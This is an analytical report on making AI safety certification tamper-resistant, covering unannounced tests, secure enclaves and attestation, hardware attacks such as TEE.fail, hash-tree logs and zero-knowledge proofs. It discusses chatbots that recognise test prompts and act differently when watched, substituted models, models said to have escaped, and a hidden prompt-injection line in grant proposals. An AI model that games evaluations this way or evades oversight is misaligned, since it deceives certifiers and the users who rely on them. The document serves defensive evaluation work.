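**Fresh prompts** make memorised answers useless, but they also give the applicant a new chance to be lucky, which the old prompts would not. The operator can solve this with a confirmation test, which requires a chatbot that passes to pass again on new prompts. A chatbot with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass again only about 2 per cent of the time, so even a retailer that made 27 attempts would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing both stages. New prompts cost money, and the operator has to check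 that they are as difficult as the old ones, or a chatbot could pass or fail because of the set it got.

**Disclosing every attempt** removes most of the benefit of luck without limiting anyone's testing. If the retailer's 27 scores were public, readers could see that the best one wasn't typical. They could also average the scores, and an average over 27,000 different prompts would usually fall within 0.4 points of the true 90 per cent. Disclosure might discourage developers from testing early versions, when testing is most useful. The operator could reduce this problem by offering separate practice tests with public prompts, as MLCommons does, and disclosing only official attempts. But the operator can't disclose practice runs that the retailer does on its own computers with an imitation of the test.

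**Unannounced tests of the deployed product** are the only one of these remedies that can reveal a substituted model. A cryptographic record can tie a result to a particular model, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) aims to do, but it doesn't help if the certified model behaves differently towards shoppers. The operator has to test the chatbot on the retailer's website, after the retailer has agreed to be tested but without telling it the date. Each test should use new prompts, because the retailer and any company behind its chatbot can read the ones they receive. Any requests for customers' addresses should target invented accounts.

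The tester also has to look like a shopper. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements in the Ad Library, its public search tool for advertisements. The report said Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up. The regulators found fewer fraudulent advertisements afterwards, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks of its advertisers. A retailer could do much the same if all the test questions came from the operator's office network or from accounts that never bought anything.

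An unannounced test can be small. The chatbot that recognises tests would fail about 10 of 200 realistic prompts, while an acceptable one with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would fail about two. If the certification body ordered a full retest after six or more failures, it would retest the first chatbot about 93 per cent of the time and the second less than 2 per cent of the time.

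## Trials of secure enclaves for private testing

A secure enclave is meant to keep the test prompts secret from the applicant and the model secret from the operator. Each side sends its secrets to a protected area of a computer that neither can look inside, and only the result comes out. Researchers have tried this with a small public model and, in 2026, with a commercial model from Google.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted, could protect the same secrets without special hardware. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, so a reply that normally takes a second could take almost three hours. An enclave is much faster because the chip decrypts the data before working on them, but the parties then have to trust the chip.

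### How an enclave hides its contents

On an ordinary server, a program keeps its data in memory in readable form, so whoever controls the server can copy the data. A processor with an enclave encrypts what the enclave writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. To encrypt memory, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk. A cloud employee who removed the memory modules or the hard disk should therefore find only scrambled data.

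Intel's SGX, an older type of enclave, protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX for complex work such as running a language model. But TDX users have to trust more software, because a flaw anywhere in the virtual machine's operating system could expose the protected data.

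Large models also need a GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode, in which the GPU and the CPU encrypt the data that pass between them. This mode depends on a trusted enclave on the CPU, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. The H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues, and doesn't protect the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's later B100 encrypts both the memory and the links.

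### What attestation proves

Before the operator of the refusal test sends its 1,000 prompts to an enclave, it needs to know that the enclave is running the agreed software and not a program that forwards the prompts to the retailer. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software the enclave is running.

As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. The chip puts the hashes in a report and signs it, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The operator sends a random number with its request for the report, and the report must include that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave created when it started. If all the hashes match the ones the operator expects, the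 operator encrypts the prompts with that key, so only this enclave can read them.

The GPU needs its own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU signs a report on its driver and firmware, which the recipient compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The recipient also checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificates. In the paper's trials, checking the processor and the GPU together took about 1.2 seconds, so attestation adds almost no time to a test.

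An operator that receives the hash of a program it has never examined knows that some fixed program is running, but not what the program does. To find out, outsiders need the source code and a way to rebuild the software bit for bit. Rebuilt copies often don't match the original, because the tools may insert the date or other details that differ between computers. If the software can be rebuilt exactly, anyone can read the source code, compile it and compare the hash with the one in the attestation. The operator can also leave this work to somebody it trusts. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

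The source code also has to be safe. Trask and colleagues note that if an enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could change the software after the chip has signed its hashes. Schambach and colleagues found a similar gap in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. Its administrators can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read its data. The paper's remedy is to give the decryption keys only to the program that needs them, after attesting it separately, and to switch off functions that copy memory.

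Even with perfect source code, the parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The lowest layers of software, which Intel or AMD supplies with the processor, are secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues note that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them against a single customer. In their view, the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave. That is reassuring if the two are separate companies and neither has a stake in the test.

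### A test that customers can check

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, uses enclaves in a three-stage procedure to test a model and later show customers that they are using the tested version.

The enclaves in the trial had little memory, so the model had to be compressed by storing each weight with fewer digits. The developer encrypts the full model and sends it to an enclave. The enclave compresses it, computes a hash of each version and publishes a signed statement that the compressed version came from the full one.

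In an attested test, the tester and a regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. The developer and the tester then check the attestation of a fresh enclave and send it their encrypted files. The test runs in a walled-off area inside the enclave so that malicious code in the model or the test program can't interfere with the record. The enclave publishes a single overall score in a public log, along with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

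**Proof to customers.** The company runs its live service in another enclave, which fetches the earlier statements from the log. The enclave computes the hash of the loaded model and shuts down if it doesn't match those statements. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply, along with a signed statement that links the reply to the prompt, the model and the test score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could show the statement to a regulator as evidence.

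The last stage, if it works, would stop the furniture retailer from passing the test with one chatbot and putting another on its website. But the retailer would have to serve every shopper from an enclave, and the shopper's browser or app would have to check the signatures, since few shoppers would do it themselves.

According to the text, the statement from the test covers the score, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave must also sign the score, or someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

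Compression is a more serious weakness. The procedure lets the developer test a compressed model and offer the full one to customers, on the grounds that the compressed model is a valid approximation. The signed statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. One version of a chatbot could refuse a request that the other complies with, so a certificate should name the version tested.

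### What the Cambridge trial cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with freely available weights, in enclaves rented from Amazon. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice exam questions, news articles to summarise, and messages that might provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same prompts on two ordinary processors and on a GPU, which had enough memory for the uncompressed model.

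| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 2.6% |

According to a table in the paper, a token from the enclave costs about 48 times as much as one from the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times given in the introduction and conclusion is actually the ratio between the ordinary four-core processor and the GPU ($2.61 to $0.12 in the same table).

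Most of that difference comes from hardware rather than secrecy. The enclave was only about 10 per cent slower than the ordinary four-core processor. It cost 2.2 times as much per token mainly because Amazon's system needs a larger machine, which doubles the hourly price. The rest of the difference comes from running the language model without a GPU, because Amazon's enclaves didn't support them.

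Generating 1,000 replies of 100 tokens each with the retailer's chatbot would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours in the enclave, compared with 12 cents and about eight minutes on the GPU. Both costs are negligible compared with the wages of the people who write the prompts and read the doubtful replies. The difference in time matters more, especially for models that write thousands of tokens before they answer.

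The first three set-ups ran the same compressed model, yet its rate of toxic replies ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's replies. An enclave would sign either figure, and both would be genuine. In the enclave, the compressed model got 51.4 per cent of the exam questions right. The paper gives both 54.6 and 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, so it isn't clear how much compression reduced accuracy.

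The participants also had to trust Amazon, which designs these enclaves and runs the cloud that hosts them. This setup therefore lacks the safeguard that Trask and colleagues rely on, which is that two companies would have to collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makes of enclave, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a forged score less likely, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the model and the prompts.

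### The 2024 pilot

The Cambridge trial used a public model, so it couldn't show whether a company would entrust a secret one to an enclave. An earlier pilot had the same limitation. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute. They tested GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology data set that the institute hosted.

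Trask (of both OpenMined and Google) and colleagues describe the pilot as a small proof of concept that identified the security features still missing. The main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not computing speed. Five questions are far too few to measure anything about a model, but they were enough to find out whether three organisations could get the software running together.

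### Google's double-blind test

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test in which the model and the prompts were both real secrets. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One set of prompts came from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and were handled by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied the other set, on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

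The procedure has to deal with secret code as well as secret data. A developer may not want to reveal how its model works, and a tester may not want to reveal how it scores replies. But neither can safely let the other run unknown code next to its secrets, because that code might copy them. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, which can't send anything out of the enclave.

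A full test has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its model and the code that runs it, the tester gathers its prompts and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents a GPU enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions to practise with.
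5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reads the other's code, sees the results of the check on the hidden parts, and approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

In the trial, however, several of the guarantees were incomplete, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The table compares their design with what AVERI got.

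| What the tester needs to know | How the design would show it | What the trial provided |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's code can't send the prompts out | The tester reads the code, and a program checks the hidden parts | Some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor checked |
| The system software matches its published source | Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes | Published reference values and an externally validated build process, but no independent rebuild |
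| The attestation is genuine | Each side verifies the signatures itself | Google's services signed and verified the report |

To make all the code checkable, Google would have had to run Gemini entirely with open-source components, which the team considered too much work for this project. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the system software because Google's private signing keys go into each build.

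Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and verified the attestation, but it was not supposed to see AVERI's prompts. The attestation alone could not rule out Google reading them, so AVERI had to rely partly on Google's honesty and reputation. Google took less risk because its model never left its own cloud.

The arrangement was still an improvement on an API test, because AVERI encrypted its prompts and reading them would probably have required a deliberate act. Trask and colleagues present accidental contamination as one of the main problems they want to solve, and the trial looks convincing for that purpose. Their broader claim of "cryptographic guarantees" fits the design better than the trial.

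The paper gives no scores for how safely Gemini replied, not even a total, and doesn't report how many prompts it answered. It puts the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and the team published no measurement of its own. The trial shows only that Google and three outside organisations could agree on such a test and complete it.

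The trial also used Flash Lite, the small, cheap member of a model family that Google released in 2025, and ran it on a single H100 GPU. The most advanced models need many GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a study in which confidential machines exchanged data at only 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of GPUs, which will show whether the leading models can be tested this way.

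They speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, because the hash would no longer match. That doesn't follow, because the chip takes the hash as the software loads. The team's own example of an administrator who logs in later shows that software can change afterwards. Stopping a model like those that escaped in the summer of 2026 would require a monitor that keeps checking during the test.

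### How much an enclave slows a model down

Independent measurements differ on how much confidential mode slows GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ran a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on a rented H100. Confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 4.4 to 7.5 per cent, so NVIDIA's figure of under 5 per cent is at the favourable end of their range. Intel helped to fund their work and provided hardware, which is more of a concern for their praise of Intel's processor enclaves than for their results on NVIDIA's GPU.

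Schambach and colleagues measured a much larger effect on the newer H200. With a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion weights, confidential mode added an overhead of 62.8 per cent when the model processed one request at a time and 35.0 per cent when it processed 64 together. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, which sells enclave software, so they had a reason to play down the overhead. That makes this result more credible than their finding that Scontain's own software adds no further overhead.

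Both teams found that the overhead shrinks when the GPU has more work to do at once. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting and copying data between the processor and the GPU, and in a large batch the GPU spends more of its time calculating. Schambach and colleagues call their results similar to the earlier ones, which is true of this pattern but not of the size of the overhead. The difference may come from their faster software, which leaves less calculation to overlap with the copying, or from their pre-production server, but nobody has published a comparison that would show which.

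Even the higher figures are tolerable for a hosted safety test, because the operator has all its prompts ready and can send them efficiently in large batches. A run that takes eight minutes on an ordinary GPU would still finish within half an hour. But a company that served all its customers from an enclave, as the Cambridge procedure requires, would face the slowdown every day.

Some designs save time by keeping only the most sensitive parts of a model inside the enclave and running the rest on an unprotected GPU. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on one such design that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. An operator that advertises an enclave should therefore tell applicants whether the whole model runs inside it.

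### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device between a server's memory and the slot that the memory plugs into. On current servers, encrypting the same enclave data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a main cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, because an attacker can exploit it without breaking the encryption.

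The TEE.fail attack works on the newest kind of memory, and therefore on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports and run unprotected programs that appeared to be in an enclave. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which confirms how much a GPU's protection depends on the processor.

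The attacker needs physical access to the server. A description quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also take over the kernel, the core of the server's operating system. The server's owner could meet both conditions.

Suppose the operator lets the retailer run the test package on its own premises, relying on an enclave to hide the prompts. A dishonest retailer with the right skills could take its time attacking the enclave, steal its attestation key and forge reports that look genuine. The operator would then send its hidden prompts to a machine that saves them all. *TEE Anchor* considers machines in a guarded data centre more resistant because a visitor would struggle to attach anything to a server, but the guards don't protect anyone from the company that runs the data centre. In the Gemini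 trial, that company was Google, so the trial relied on trusting Google not to modify its own servers. It seems very unlikely that Google would do so to steal a few safety prompts.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD also published an advisory. Neither company plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. After Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a feature of some of its processors that adds protection. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove the weakness, because it lies in the chip's design.

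The manufacturers' position is consistent, because they stated these limits before the attacks. But people who sell or use enclaves often promise more. Chuang and colleagues attacked several services designed specifically so that users would not have to trust the operator. They report that some services have since begun to verify where a machine is, or to accept only chips known to be in secure buildings. A testing platform could do the same by accepting attestations only from a named data centre that belongs to neither the applicant nor the operator.

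Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The attack extracts the secret the chip uses to derive its attestation keys. Trask and colleagues argue that a machine can't misreport which version of its security software it runs, because the signing key depends on the version. But someone who held a Milan chip's secret could presumably derive the key for any version and pass off an unpatched machine as patched. The Gemini trial used an Intel processor, so this attack didn't apply to it. An operator should still decide in advance which chips it accepts, and repeat the tests or withdraw the results if researchers later break one of those chips.

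### Why an enclave can't rescue a poor test

An attestation can show that a particular program ran on a particular model and produced a particular score, but not whether that score is misleading. If the scoring program in the refusal test counts polite compliance as refusal, the enclave will still sign the inflated score. Running the test in an enclave also doesn't prevent a chatbot from recognising test prompts. If the retailer takes the test 27 times and shows buyers only the best result, the signatures on that result will still be valid, so buyers would also need a public log of all official attempts.

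The retailer's instructions, filters and access to orders affect what its chatbot does, so the test has to include them, either inside the enclave or in a realistic copy of the shop's systems. If the retailer rents its language model, the model's owner has to join the test and load the weights into the enclave. Otherwise, the chatbot will still send every prompt to the owner's computers.

Secrecy can make a poor test harder to notice. When neither the prompts nor the replies leave the enclave, outsiders can't see that half the prompts are near-copies or that the scorer misreads a common phrase. The Cambridge procedure reduces this risk by having a regulator read the prompts and agree to the test beforehand. But the regulator can't foresee every strange reply, and the enclave releases only the final score.

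In the Gemini trial, AVERI decrypted the replies and had them judged by its staff, who could catch replies that a program would misread. But the attestation covered only how the replies were produced, so anyone relying on the score has to trust AVERI's staff and their records. An operator could combine the two methods by running an automatic scorer inside the enclave and releasing a random sample of replies to human reviewers. If the reviewers often disagreed with the scorer, the operator would know that the signed score was wrong.

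## Signed test records and zero-knowledge proofs

A signed run record in a public log lets people look up what the operator ran on a given day and check that nobody has edited the entry since. They may need to do this six months after the furniture retailer's refusal test, if a buyer asks which chatbot passed or a shopper complains that the certified chatbot gave away her address. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular model produced the recorded score, without revealing the model.

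### The record of one run

A record of the retailer's test could look like this:

| Field | Entry in the example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Scheme, test version, "third official attempt" | Everyone |
| Model | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer, or the owner's version name if the model is rented | Everyone |
| Instructions and filters | Hash with a secret random number mixed in | Everyone sees the hash; the text stays private |
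| Test set | One hash for all 1,000 prompts, also with random numbers mixed in | Everyone sees the hash; the prompts stay with the operator |
| Test program and scorer | Hash of each | Everyone sees the hashes; the certification body can read the code |
| Settings | Randomness, maximum length of a reply | Everyone |
| Network rules | Version of the test environment, permitted connections, actual connections | Everyone sees the version and any breach; the certification body sees the addresses |
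| Random seeds | One for choosing the prompts, one for the chatbot's replies | The first stays secret while the prompts are in use |
| Times | Start and end | Everyone, after the run |
| Results | 993 refusals out of 1,000; reviewers changed 4 verdicts | Everyone sees the totals; verdicts on single prompts stay secret |
| Signatures | Retailer, operator, certification body | Everyone |

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its apparently random choices. Repeating the run with the same seed, settings and hardware should give the same replies. On a different chip, a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it, so a retest may produce the same score from different text.

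Some fields need a random number because a plain hash protects only what nobody can guess. If the operator published a hash of the number of refusals for one category of prompts, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched. A short instruction such as "never reveal an address" is nearly as easy to guess. Mixing in a long random number before hashing prevents this. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, because it hides the content and stops its author from later claiming it was different. Nobody can guess a model's weights, but without the random number, matching hashes would still reveal that two shops use the same model.

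The retailer should sign the hash of its chatbot before the test, so it can't later claim the operator tested the wrong files. The operator signs the complete record at the end, and the certification body signs its decision. These signatures show who made each statement, but not whether it is true. If the operator writes "no outgoing connections" without checking, its signature is still valid.

### A public log built from hashes

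An operator that keeps its test records only on its own computers could rewrite an embarrassing record and sign it again. The operator can make such changes detectable by entering every record in a public log built as a tree of hashes.

Suppose the log has four records, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each record, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and does the same with C's and D's. It then hashes those two results into a single hash, called the root, which it signs and publishes. Any change to C would change the root. To show that C is in the log, the operator gives the buyer D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The buyer hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, then hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the final hash with the published root.

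Each additional level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are enough to show that the retailer's record is in a log of about a million. The buyer doesn't need to see any of the other records.

Anyone who has saved an old root can also check that the operator has only added records since. If the log grows from 1,048,576 records to 2,097,152, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one. The operator supplies the hash of the right half. The checker combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. Other sizes require a few more hashes. The check works only if somebody saves the old roots. Outsiders also need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show buyers one log and the certification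 body another. The accreditation body could both save the roots and compare them.

The operator can hash its 1,000 hidden prompts, each with its own random number, into a smaller tree. If one prompt is later disputed, the operator can reveal it and show with ten hashes that it belonged to the test, while keeping the other 999 secret.

The log proves nothing about the quality of a test, and it can't reveal unrecorded runs. If the retailer made 27 attempts, the operator could log only the last. A scheme can make this harder by requiring the operator to number each attempt and log its start before releasing any prompts. A start without a result would then need an explanation. The operator and retailer could still conspire to run the test without logging it.

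A genuine entry can still mislead a buyer after the certification body has withdrawn the certificate. The body can't delete the entry from such a log, only add a later one recording the withdrawal. A retailer could show the original entry with its 20 valid hashes and leave out the withdrawal. Buyers therefore also need a recent signed statement of the certificate's status.

### Proving a score without showing the model

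Readers of a run record still have to believe that the model with the recorded hash produced the recorded results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how a model's owner can prove this for a published test:

1. The owner publishes a hash of the weights.
2. Software translates the model into a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. This requires rounding the weights.
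3. The owner runs the model on each test input and keeps the input, the output and the hash.
4. The owner produces a proof that weights with the published hash turn this input into this output.
5. A checker verifies the proofs and counts the correct answers. The owner can instead prove the count as well, so that only the total becomes public.

The proof can be short because the checker doesn't repeat the calculation. In a typical design, the prover encodes every step in polynomials, formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. These satisfy a certain equation at every point only if all the steps are correct. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so the checker tests the equation at a random point. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses a range of about 10^76 numbers, so a false calculation of that degree would have a less than 1 in 10^70 chance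 of passing such a check. Random terms added to the polynomials keep the weights hidden.

The proof guarantees the score only on those inputs. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a proven accuracy of over 99 per cent on test data its developer already knew can score below 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. It concludes that the test data must be independent of the model. The retailer should therefore publish the model's hash before the operator selects the prompts.

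Scoring also makes the refusal test harder to prove. If an AI model decides which replies count as refusals, the proof has to cover that model too, which takes more computation. Neither the proof nor an enclave's attestation can cover human reviewers' verdicts.

### Prototypes from 2024 to 2026

The largest language model that South and colleagues tried was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights. Proving a single token took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds), and the prover needed a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. South and colleagues call their system "extremely slow", even though several of them work for EZKL, the company behind the software.

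*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extended the idea to training with a system called ZKAudit. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that it trained the model honestly on that data. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the model and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), ZKAudit supports an image classifier and a recommendation model, and an auditor could ask whether the training data contain copyrighted work. ZKAudit reveals the model's design but not its weights, and it can't detect whether somebody manipulated the data before training.

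Later systems handle much larger models. Chen and colleagues produced a proof for one token from Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on the same model. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) used a laptop for a nanoGPT the same size as the one South and colleagues had tried, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used 32 processor threads for versions of GPT-2. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with up to 13 billion weights.

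| Source | Year | Weights in the model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 2024 | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| *Jolt Atlas* | 2026 | 250,000 | One run of the model | 14 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 2026 | 124 million (GPT-2 Small) | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | 6 billion (GPT-J) | Two tokens | 1,398 seconds |
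| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | 7 billion (Llama-2-7B) | One token | 2,645 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 2026 | 7 billion (Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM) | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens, for the operations the system covers | 131 seconds |

The two nanoGPT results differ by a factor of almost 200, but some of that difference is because they were run on different machines. The other rows are even harder to compare, because ZKTorch runs on CPUs and zkLLM on a GPU. Some published times are also estimates. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives about 14 minutes for all of GPT-2 Small on a GPU, but projects this from proofs of narrower layers on a CPU.

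The amount of text that one proof covers matters most for the refusal test. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 replies of 100 tokens each. With a 7-billion-weight model, one server would take more than eight years to produce a separate ZKTorch proof for every token. But once a reply is finished, the prover has all its words and can in principle check them in a single run of the model. One proof per reply would take about four and a half days in total at zkLLM's speed, or about 36 hours at the speed in *zkLLMPoT*, though the 36 hours leave out the operations that system doesn't cover.

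The operator could reduce the work by asking for proofs of only some replies. The retailer would first commit to all 1,000 replies, and the operator would then choose 200 at random. If the retailer had altered 20 of the replies, the operator would have about a 99 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them, and the retailer couldn't produce a valid proof for it. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured large savings from sampling, but they used a stream of only 300 inputs. At their lowest rate, one proof per 1,000 inputs, one of their models took less time on average than without proofs, which suggests that no inputs were sampled.

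Rounding the weights had little effect on accuracy in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The score of BERT, a model that answers questions about a text, fell from 90.9 to 90.1 per cent, and an image classifier's score fell from 76.5 to 76.0. GPT-J's score rose slightly. The comparison doesn't include Llama-2-7B. A change of half a percentage point would be small in most uses, but it equals five prompts in the refusal test, which allows only ten failures. The retailer should therefore put the rounded version on its website.

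*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster method. The owner commits to all the intermediate values of a run in a tree of hashes, which takes about 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the model. However, each proof includes some of the weights, so the method suits open models better than a retailer's secret one.

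### Proofs compared with encrypted computation

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the retailer's model from the operator but not the operator's prompts from the retailer, because the retailer has to run the model on those prompts to produce the proof. Wang states that a provider using NanoZK sees the prompts as plain text. The operator could produce the proof instead, which would protect buyers from an operator that invents scores, but the retailer would have to give it the model files.

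Encrypted computation can hide the prompts, but homomorphic encryption can multiply the computing time by up to 10,000. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate the replies together, each holding pieces of the model and the prompts that look random on their own. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that takes 22.1 seconds to produce one token from Llama-2-7B. At that rate, the refusal test's 100,000 tokens would take about 26 days if produced one after another. The retailer and the operator would have to trust the organisations not to combine their pieces.

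Wang points out that neither form of encrypted computation lets outsiders check that the claimed model ran, so a retailer could process the encrypted prompts with a more cautious chatbot. A platform that wanted to hide the prompts and verify the model would have to combine the methods and accept the overhead of each.

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in other people, but they still require some. Some systems, including ZKTorch, depend on secret numbers that a group generates once and then destroys. Cheating is impossible as long as at least one member was honest. A mistake in the software that translates the model could also produce a valid proof of the wrong calculation. An enclave takes far less computation, but its users have to trust the chip.

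Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs for checking single decisions on demand when the evidence has to remain valid for months. This is reasonable for small models. Their proof for a simple statistical model with 110 weights took about 0.6 seconds. That is more than 100,000 times as long as running the model, but fast enough for a disputed loan application.

### Evidence that keeps a certificate current

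A run record describes one day, whereas the European project presented in *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep certificates for cloud services continuously up to date. Programs called evidence extractors collect facts about a service, and other programs compare them with the requirements of a certification scheme. In one example, the system checks every five minutes that a service uses version 1.2 or later of an encryption protocol. If a check fails, the certificate shows a minor or major deviation until the certificate's owner fixes the problem.

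EMERALD records hashes of the evidence in a blockchain, a log that several computers keep jointly, so that tampering can be detected. When Banse and colleagues wrote their paper, they had preliminary versions of all the components but had not finished connecting them. They could already record hashes through the central evidence store and were still testing how to send them directly from the extractors. The four planned pilots with companies had not started, and collecting evidence on the fairness or robustness of AI models was still only a goal.

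In the retailer's case, an extractor could hash the model file on the shop's server every five minutes and compare the hash with the certificate. Recording the result immediately would prevent anybody from changing it later. But the extractor would run on a server the retailer controls, so a dishonest retailer could point it at the certified file while using another model to answer shoppers.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies signed records to a funding agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write their proposals to suit them, but the applicants want evidence that it followed those rules. In the paper's design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes of the approved model, rules and instructions. An enclave then signs a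 record for each proposal, and the record goes into a log built as a tree of hashes.

The record includes one hash of the file the applicant sent and another of the cleaned text given to the model. Cleaning is necessary because an applicant could hide an instruction such as "assign the maximum score" in white text. With both hashes, an auditor can repeat the cleaning and check that the agency didn't also drop a page. Bicakci has not built the system, so its cost and reliability are unknown. Bicakci notes that such a record shows that the agency applied its rules, not that the rules are fair, and warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved versions itself. A testing operator that approves its own test versions has the same conflict.

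### When a hosted model changes without notice

If the retailer rents its language model, the model's owner can replace it without changing its name. Wang lists several ways to do this quietly, such as using a cheaper model, rounding the weights more coarsely or returning stored answers. Wang says that only contracts now deter owners from doing so. An owner may also have a good reason for a change, such as repairing a safety fault.

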